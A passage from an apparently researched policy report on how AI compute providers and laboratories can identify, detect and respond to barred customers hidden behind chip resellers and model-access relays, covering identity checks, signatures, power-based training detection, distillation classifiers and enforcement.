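An investigator who already has a suspect's email address can sometimes find it among hashed addresses by hashing it in the same way and searching for the result. This works only if the reseller hashed the plain address without mixing in a secret value.

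### Digital signatures

A digital signature would stop a reseller from inventing its customers' consent. The customer has a private key, a secret number that its software can use to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the message since. The fields described above are unsigned plain text, so a reseller can enter anything in them.

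An examiner would check the customer and record its public key. The customer would then sign each request along with the time and a serial number, so that the reseller could not reuse a signature. The reseller would forward the signed request, and the provider would check the signature against the examiner's list of keys.

Signing whole requests is a problem for honest resellers that edit them, as the dictation program does, because any change invalidates the signature. It would be simpler for the customer to sign a short permit stating its code, the date and the largest number of requests it expects to send.

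For rented chips, each customer could sign its own line in the assignment log. Suppose the log lists 20 chips for each of the 40 customers, but one of them actually has 605. The other 39 would each have to sign for chips they never had. Some might do it as a favour, but the reseller would need all 39 to do it.

How far a customer's signature can be trusted depends on who creates the signing key. A reseller that issues keys to its customers may keep copies, which would let it sign anything in their names. Even if only the customer holds the key, a signature does not prove who benefits from the computing, because the customer can lend the key or resell access.

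### A third party that holds the names

Resellers that fear losing their customers can give the customers' names to a third party, which passes only codes to the provider. Identity checks on individuals already work in a similar way. The verification company Persona collects, processes and stores the identity data of Claude users whom Anthropic asks for documents, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*. When ChatGPT users prove their age, OpenAI receives only confirmation that they are adults, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *AI巨头收紧身份验证* (2026).

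For a reseller's customers, the third party could report results such as "code 17: ownership checked, parent code 204, no restricted owner". The provider needs the parent code to recognize customers that belong to the same company. If three resellers each supply 300 chips to a different subsidiary of one company, the provider sees three customer codes with the same parent code, and can add up the 900 chips without learning any names. The third party has to assign the parent codes, because three resellers working separately would produce three different ones.

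The provider needs the customer's name in some cases, for example to apply for an export license or to answer a government demand. The agreement with the third party should list those cases. Otherwise the reseller can object each time, and the provider will wait for an answer while the customer keeps computing.

The arrangement also collects many companies' confidential records in one place, which makes the third party an attractive target for thieves. It can store less by deleting copies of passports soon after checking them, while keeping company documents for as long as an audit might need them.

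A customer that buys from several providers raises a further problem, because each of them sees only part of its use. Heim and Egan suggest a method called private set intersection, with which two providers can find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. One common version works like this:

1. Both providers convert each customer's registration number, x, into a large number, h(x), by the same public method.
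2. Provider A raises its numbers to a secret power a, and provider B raises its own to a secret power b. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime number, which makes the powers practically impossible to work out.
3. They exchange the results, and each applies its own secret power to the other's numbers.
4. A customer on both lists now appears as the same number, h(x)^(ab), on both, because the order of the two powers makes no difference. The other numbers match nothing and reveal no names.

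The method finds only exact matches. One company's subsidiaries in Singapore, Dubai and Tokyo have different registration numbers, so the providers would have to compare the number of the ultimate parent, which they know only after tracing the owners. If an ownership record is false, they may identify the wrong parent, and the method can't correct that error.

Competitors that compare customer lists also have to consider antitrust law. Egan and Heim note that US authorities have accepted the sharing of information about cyber threats, and they recommend similar guidance for computing providers. In their later paper, Heim and Egan propose that providers report to the government every six months how much computing they have contracted to each region. This may reduce the antitrust risk because information would flow only from providers to the government, but the reports would identify regions,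 not companies.

### Identity checks at AI laboratories

Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves before using its advanced models through its API. A person must submit a physical identity document, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*. One person can therefore verify about four organisations a year. Through this check, OpenAI can identify a person connected with the reseller, but it learns nothing about the reseller's customers.

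Most of the identity checks that began in 2026 apply to individual users. In April, Anthropic started asking some of these users for a selfie and a passport or other government ID. The checks cover its Free, Pro and Max accounts but not its Team, Enterprise or API customers (Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*).

It is unclear how many users this affects. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson described them as a small group whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned. But Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* also mentions verification for access to certain capabilities and as part of routine checks. OpenAI too sometimes asks for a government document to confirm that someone may use its services (OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*).

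These checks can disrupt relays that share subscriptions among many people, because each account is supposed to belong to one person. They do much less about an authorised reseller, which uses the API. The checks establish who a person is, but many exclusions depend on who owns that person's employer. For example, an engineer in Singapore can show a genuine passport and still work for a subsidiary of a Hangzhou company.

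OpenAI moved closer to look-through in October 2026. Services that give others direct access to its models have needed its approval since November 20, but companies that only use a model in their own app do not need approval (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026)). Approved services must meet OpenAI's safety requirements and investigate suspected violations. They must also refuse users whom another service has banned, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026).

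The ban will be hard to apply with the current codes. Each service assigns its own codes, so one person can be "user_17" on one service and "user_902" on another. If both services hashed the same email address in the same way, the codes would match, but a person could avoid this by using a second email address. The services would need verified names or codes from a shared third party.

Some services don't have their customers' names, so they can't pass them to the provider. b.ai, founded by the entrepreneur Justin Sun, has more than two million users, who can log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously. Huxiu expects b.ai either to overhaul this arrangement or to give up OpenAI's models. A blockchain account works well as a technical end-user identifier because it is stable and unique, but it doesn't show who the user is.

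Identity checks make large-scale use more expensive, even if they also create a market in borrowed identities, as Qian (2026) objects. Qian accepts that such barriers raise the cost of access. One extra document is a small expense for a single user, but large networks would need many. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a network with more than 20,000 accounts. If a network of that size had to verify each account as a separate organisation under OpenAI's rule, it would need more than 20,000 different documents to do so within 90 days.

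It is uncertain whether that cost is high enough to stop a well-funded laboratory. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 are a poor test because its identity checks did not cover API accounts. The deterrent is probably stronger for rented chips. In addition to a borrowed passport, a false customer renting 605 chips needs a company with a believable history, a source of money that can withstand questions, and owners who will keep up the story at every later check.

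## Detecting and dealing with an undisclosed customer

A reseller can answer every question in an identity check and still leave a customer off its list. To detect the omission, the provider needs evidence from another source. The provider's own measurements can show that the reseller has misdescribed its business, but they seldom identify the undisclosed customer.

### Recognising a large training run

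Chips that train a model together compute at the same time, then pause to exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second in a typical large run. Their power use therefore rises and falls together. Chips that work for different customers are not synchronized, so their total power use is steadier. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) reports this smoothing in a model of a data center that handles both training jobs and users' requests.

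Training also uses more of the available power than inference, the work of answering requests. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training left about 3% of power capacity spare, because all the chips peak together, while inference left about 21%.

Three research teams have used such differences to recognise training without inspecting the customer's software. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari read the counters that Nvidia builds into its chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a probe that measures the power a single chip draws. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a meter on a whole data center's electricity supply.

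| Method | Readings | Result | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counters (Rahman and Tajdari) | Nine measures, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second | 98.2% accuracy, with false alarms in 3.1% of cases without training | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, with up to eight chips at once |
| Power probe on one chip | 10 million a second | 97% accuracy | 930 five-second recordings from an Nvidia H200 |
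| Data center meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | At least two a second | At least 96% of training runs detected, with 1% false alarms | Simulated power data |

The chip counters are the most practical choice for a cloud company. They cost nothing extra to read and contain none of the customer's code or data, which removes much of the privacy objection. The provider can also adjust the program to raise fewer false alarms, but it will then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect cloud companies to prefer that setting and regulators to prefer one that catches more training but raises more false alarms.

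Rahman and Tajdari also tested their program on disguised training. It recognised at least 99.6% of it when several chips worked together, but only 43% to 87% in the hardest single-chip cases. The multi-chip result is encouraging because a large customer has to use many chips together. But eight chips are far fewer than 605, and the results hold only if the counter readings are genuine. On bare metal the reseller runs the machine's software, so the provider can't simply trust readings that pass through that software.

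An outside meter avoids that problem, and it might suit a data center landlord even better than a cloud company, because the landlord of a company like Megaspeed supplies floor space and electricity but has no access to the servers. If the tenant says it serves hundreds of small customers, but the building's power use pulses once a second, the landlord has a reason to ask about the tenant's largest customer.

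However, nobody has yet shown that this works in a real building. In the simulation, one run took 90% of the AI computing power behind the meter, whereas the customer with 605 of a reseller's 800 chips would take about 76%, and less if other resellers shared the meter. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that other work with a regular cycle can be mistaken for training. Their method still caught at least 87% of runs over a day when the operator tried to hide the training.

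False alarms matter for single chips too. If 800 chips were only answering requests, a false-alarm rate of 3.1% would make about 25 of them look like training chips at any moment, so a few flagged chips are very weak evidence of training. Hundreds of flagged chips would be strong evidence of a large training run if the network records also showed them exchanging data as one group.

Customers rent AI chips to train models, so detecting a training run, even with certainty, is not in itself evidence of a breach. The detection matters when it contradicts the reseller's assignment log. If the reseller has reported a customer with 605 chips, a training run of that size confirms the report.

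A provider that looks only for training will also miss customers that use chips to run finished models (inference), a use that the November 2026 export rule counts the same way as training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference could become harder to tell apart as their designs converge.

### Warning signs in model access

A laboratory can't use power readings to separate the reseller's customers, because its own chips answer everybody's requests. It looks at how accounts behave. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for three things:

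- more use than the account's subscription would normally involve
- a new account that uses its maximum allowance immediately
- a volume of requests that would normally come from a large company

All three signs depend on comparing an account's use with what its holder claims to be. They work well for a personal subscription that somebody uses day and night. They are less useful for an authorised reseller, which is expected to send as many requests as a large company and may have customers waiting on the day it opens its account.

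The provider needs to compare a reseller's traffic with the business the reseller described. A dictation program for dentists should send medical notes, and its traffic should grow as clinics sign up. If its traffic rises tenfold overnight and most of the new requests concern programming, the provider should ask why. The reason may be innocent, such as a new product for software firms.

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort requests by type, to look for signs of distillation, including requests that make Claude write out its reasoning step by step, which is valuable material for training another model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Such a prompt is unremarkable by itself but becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

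Inside a reseller's account, those requests would be mixed with other customers' requests. A customer that sends 2% of the account's traffic may barely affect the classifier's result for the whole account, even if its own requests are almost identical to one another. End-user identifiers would let the laboratory run the classifier on each customer's requests separately.

Anthropic has also built tools that find coordinated activity across accounts. For an authorised reseller, the most telling link would be a payment card, member of staff or server shared with an account the laboratory has already closed. A shared card is stronger evidence than a shared server host, because two unrelated companies can easily rent servers from the same host but are unlikely to pay with the same card.

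These defences mainly look for distillation, which only some of the excluded users attempt. A Chinese bank's subsidiary in Singapore that used Claude to draft letters would probably trigger none of them, although Anthropic's ownership rule bars it. Anthropic's announcement gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how many legitimate accounts the classifiers flag.

Payments from an end user to a relay never appear in the laboratory's accounts, but an investigator may be able to trace those made in cryptocurrency, because anyone can inspect transfers on a public blockchain. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis surveyed 100 relays and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value follows an ordinary currency (Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026)).

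Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rise in the days after a new American model comes out. The company, which sells software for tracing such payments, acknowledges that it cannot confirm from the data why they rise. To find a wallet's owner, an investigator usually needs records from a currency exchange.

### Why most flagged resellers are honest

Suppose a provider has 10,000 reseller accounts, 50 of which hide a barred user. Its test flags 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,950. These figures are invented, but few real tests are much more accurate. The provider then asks every flagged reseller for its customer records. Suppose 80% of the resellers hiding someone fail to produce records that match the provider's own, as do 5% of the honest ones.

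| Stage | Hide a barred user | Honest | Share that hide someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 50 | 9,950 | 0.5% |
| Flagged by the test | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| Also fail the records check | 36 | About 10 | 78% |

More than four in five of the resellers the test flags are honest. It flags only 2% of honest resellers and 90% of those hiding a customer, but honest resellers are far more common. The records check is mainly what makes the result useful, which is a strong argument for writing the right to those records into the contract.

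The calculation assumes that the two tests are independent, both among honest resellers and among those hiding a customer. An honest reseller with odd traffic, for example, must be no more likely to fail the records check than any other honest reseller. This is probably too optimistic, because a small reseller with chaotic bookkeeping may also have described its business badly, so that its ordinary traffic looks suspicious. If 20% of the honest flagged resellers failed the records check instead of 5%, about 40 of them would remain, and only 47% of the remaining resellers would be hiding a customer.

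The result also depends heavily on how many resellers hide a barred user, which nobody knows. If only five did, the same two tests would leave about four real cases and ten false ones. If 500 did, about 97% of the remaining cases would be real. A provider can estimate the number by thoroughly auditing a random sample of resellers, including those that no test has flagged. If 0.5% of resellers hide a barred user and the audit catches every case in the sample, auditing 600 resellers should find about three. The chance of finding none would be only 5%.

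Repeating a test adds to the false alarms. If a monthly test wrongly flagged 2% of honest resellers each time, and each month's errors were independent, about 21% of them would be wrongly flagged at least once within a year (1 − 0.98¹²). In practice, the same resellers would probably be flagged repeatedly, because their businesses stay unusual. The provider should therefore record why it cleared a reseller, so that staff don't repeat the investigation each month.

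The two checks together also miss 14 of the 50, because the test misses five and another nine produce convincing records. A reseller that passes both checks is therefore less likely to be hiding a customer, but it still could be.

### What to do about a flagged reseller

A flag is enough reason to question the reseller, but not enough on its own to accuse it of hiding a customer. The provider should first preserve its records, then question the reseller, limit the service, suspend it, and finally report the case, stopping as soon as it has a satisfactory explanation.

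The provider should copy its usage records, traffic logs and login data before it contacts the reseller, because routine deletion may otherwise destroy them. For model access, it may also need the text of requests, if the contract allows it to keep that text. It should record who made each copy and when, so that a court can rely on the copy. The copies should cover only the flagged account and period, because they will include data from customers who are not under suspicion.

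Questions work best when the provider can check the answers. Asking "is one customer using 605 chips?" reveals to the reseller what the provider has noticed. The provider can instead ask for the complete assignment log for a particular day and compare it with that day's network records. It can also ask for the largest customer's ownership documents and then contact that customer directly.

The reseller's deadline to answer should be short, because the customer with 605 chips would use another 43,560 chip-hours in three days. If the reseller does not answer, the provider can't just drop the inquiry, because an unanswered question about a suspicious customer could later help prove that the provider had "knowledge" under the export rule.

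While it investigates, the provider can refuse to supply more chips, cap the account's use or withhold newly released models. These limits slow a barred user and do only modest harm to an honest one, so they suit cases where the evidence is still mixed.

The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering a model's answers when a laboratory suspects distillation, so that the answers are less useful as training material. This is a poor choice for dealing with resellers. After the first test in the example, 199 of the 244 suspects were honest, and each might serve thousands of people. A dentist whose notes came back slightly wrong would not know that anyone had changed them and so could not complain, whereas a suspended customer would at least know that something had happened.

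A laboratory doesn't have to guess who is guilty if a safeguard applies to everyone. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic introduced such a safeguard in October 2026. It stops users from changing the earlier part of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. This restriction may inconvenience honest programmers who edit conversations for ordinary reasons.

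A provider is justified in suspending service if the reseller refuses to answer, if the reseller's records contradict the provider's measurements, or if the customer turns out to be excluded. A provider that learns it is supplying a restricted company above the export limit without a license should preserve the records and stop that supply at once.

For users excluded only by contract, a laboratory might prefer to watch a little longer. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could follow the campaign from data collection to launch. Watching like this can help identify an unknown end user, but the laboratory keeps supplying that user in the meantime, so it needs to set a date to stop.

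Reporting comes last because an accusation is hard to take back. Even after both checks, ten of the 46 remaining resellers in the example were honest. The report should separate what the provider measured from what it inferred, and state which other explanations it ruled out. If the law sets a reporting deadline, that takes priority over this order. A provider that may itself have broken export law needs a lawyer before it writes anything.

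### Cutting off one end user or the whole reseller

Suppose each of the 46 resellers that failed both checks has 40 customers, and 36 of those resellers are each hiding one barred user. If the provider suspended all 46 resellers, it would cut off the 36 barred users and 1,804 other customers. If each reseller disconnected only the customer under suspicion, 46 customers would lose service, ten of them wrongly.

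Disconnecting a single customer also makes the reseller more likely to cooperate. A reseller that expects to lose its whole business if it names a barred user has a strong reason to protect that user, but it may well name the user if it expects to lose only that customer. The innocent customers also don't have to move suddenly to another supplier, which might ask them fewer questions.

In a pooled account, the reseller carries out the disconnection, so the provider should confirm it from its own records. If the customer was using 605 of the 800 busy chips, the number of busy chips should fall to 195. If it climbs back to 800 a week later, the provider should ask who the new customer is and who owns it, since the old one may have returned under another name. When the reseller sells model access instead of chips, the provider can confirm the disconnection only if requests carry reliable end-user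 identifiers.

Suspending the whole account is right when the reseller knew about the barred user, cannot say which customer used which chips, or lets the same user return. It is also right when a relay opened its account under a false name, because suspension then interrupts no permitted service. None of the relay's customers has authorised access, although some may not know it.

### Sharing information between providers

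A barred user can split its use between providers, so the NSA, CISA and FBI ask AI laboratories, cloud companies and aggregators to compare what they observe. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities.

The US government has offered to help. In April 2026 Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors, mostly Chinese, of using proxy accounts to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He wrote that the White House would share information about such attempts with American AI companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS's *Distillation AI Systems*.

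Providers gain the most from sharing suspicions they reached separately. In the example, a flag from one provider is right 18% of the time. If a second provider served the same resellers and ran an equally good test on its own data, about 91% of the resellers flagged by both would be hiding a customer, provided the two tests made independent errors.

But if the second provider flags the reseller because the first one did, the figure stays at 18%, though a third provider might take their apparent agreement as proof. Providers should therefore exchange what they saw, such as a payment link or a burst of traffic on a certain date, not just a list of suspects. They also need a way to withdraw a warning. Otherwise an honest reseller that clears its name with one provider could remain cut off by the others.

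Privacy law is easiest to satisfy when the shared information identifies equipment rather than people. For example, the list of relay servers that Markovic describes did not require any provider to reveal its customers. A laboratory could compare such a list with the addresses that send it requests. A match would justify only an inquiry, because some of the listed servers may not resell anything. Sharing staff names, identity documents or the text of requests requires a much stronger reason and is often unnecessary.

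Competition law also limits what rival providers can share, because usage data may reveal what each customer pays. An agreement to refuse the same reseller could look like a boycott. Egan and Heim suggest that legislation could protect a carefully designed scheme. Until such a law exists, it is safest for providers to share only what they need to recognise the barred user, keep that information from their sales staff, and decide separately whether to go on serving the reseller.

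### Government action against resellers

The US government has powers that providers lack, but it has used them mainly in cases involving chips. Bot Mutiny reports that when the government put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List in November 2026, it required a license for everything covered by the export regulations and said it would refuse applications by default. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides on such listings. The committee does not have to prove in court that anyone diverted a chip, so a listing is quicker than a prosecution, although this one came about two years after the inquiry into Megaspeed began.

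A listing hurts a reseller that needs more chips. It would hurt a relay much less, because a relay needs only a working API key and export law probably does not cover ordinary model access. In mid-October 2026, Zhou found that the government had not listed any Chinese model company over distillation. The Alibaba subsidiary Apex was listed in November, but over chips. Financial sanctions from the Treasury would suit relays better, since they can bar Americans from all business with a named company. The Treasury does not appear to have announced any such sanction against a reseller of model access.

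The known prosecutions also concern hardware. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a ring that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China, according to The Wire China. Many of the chips were a model that President Trump decided that same day to let Nvidia sell there. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a Chinese national and two Americans over an alleged conspiracy that included an order worth more than $100 million (Lucas (2026), in *‘Do Not Mention China’*). All three are presumed innocent unless proven guilty.

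A relay operator who only breaks a laboratory's terms does not commit a crime by doing so. An operator who uses stolen API keys or opens accounts in other people's names may be committing fraud or a computer crime, and a prosecutor would not need export law to charge them. Feldman argues that Washington already has the tools to pursue people who resell American models in China, but calling their business illegal, as Feldman does, is too broad. So is Chainalysis's description of relays as a way around US export controls.

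Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* reports that Congress raised the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2026 budget by 23%, with several million dollars set aside for semiconductor enforcement. More investigators would help with resellers that own servers, borrow from banks and rent data center space, because servers, loans and leases leave records and can be seized or withdrawn.

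Relay operators are harder to reach. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubts that the United States can defeat the trade, and American courts have little power over a seller in Beijing. But some relays run on servers in the United States, and American investigators can ask a court to order the hosting companies to hand over the operators' payment details and logs. These records may identify both the seller and its customers.
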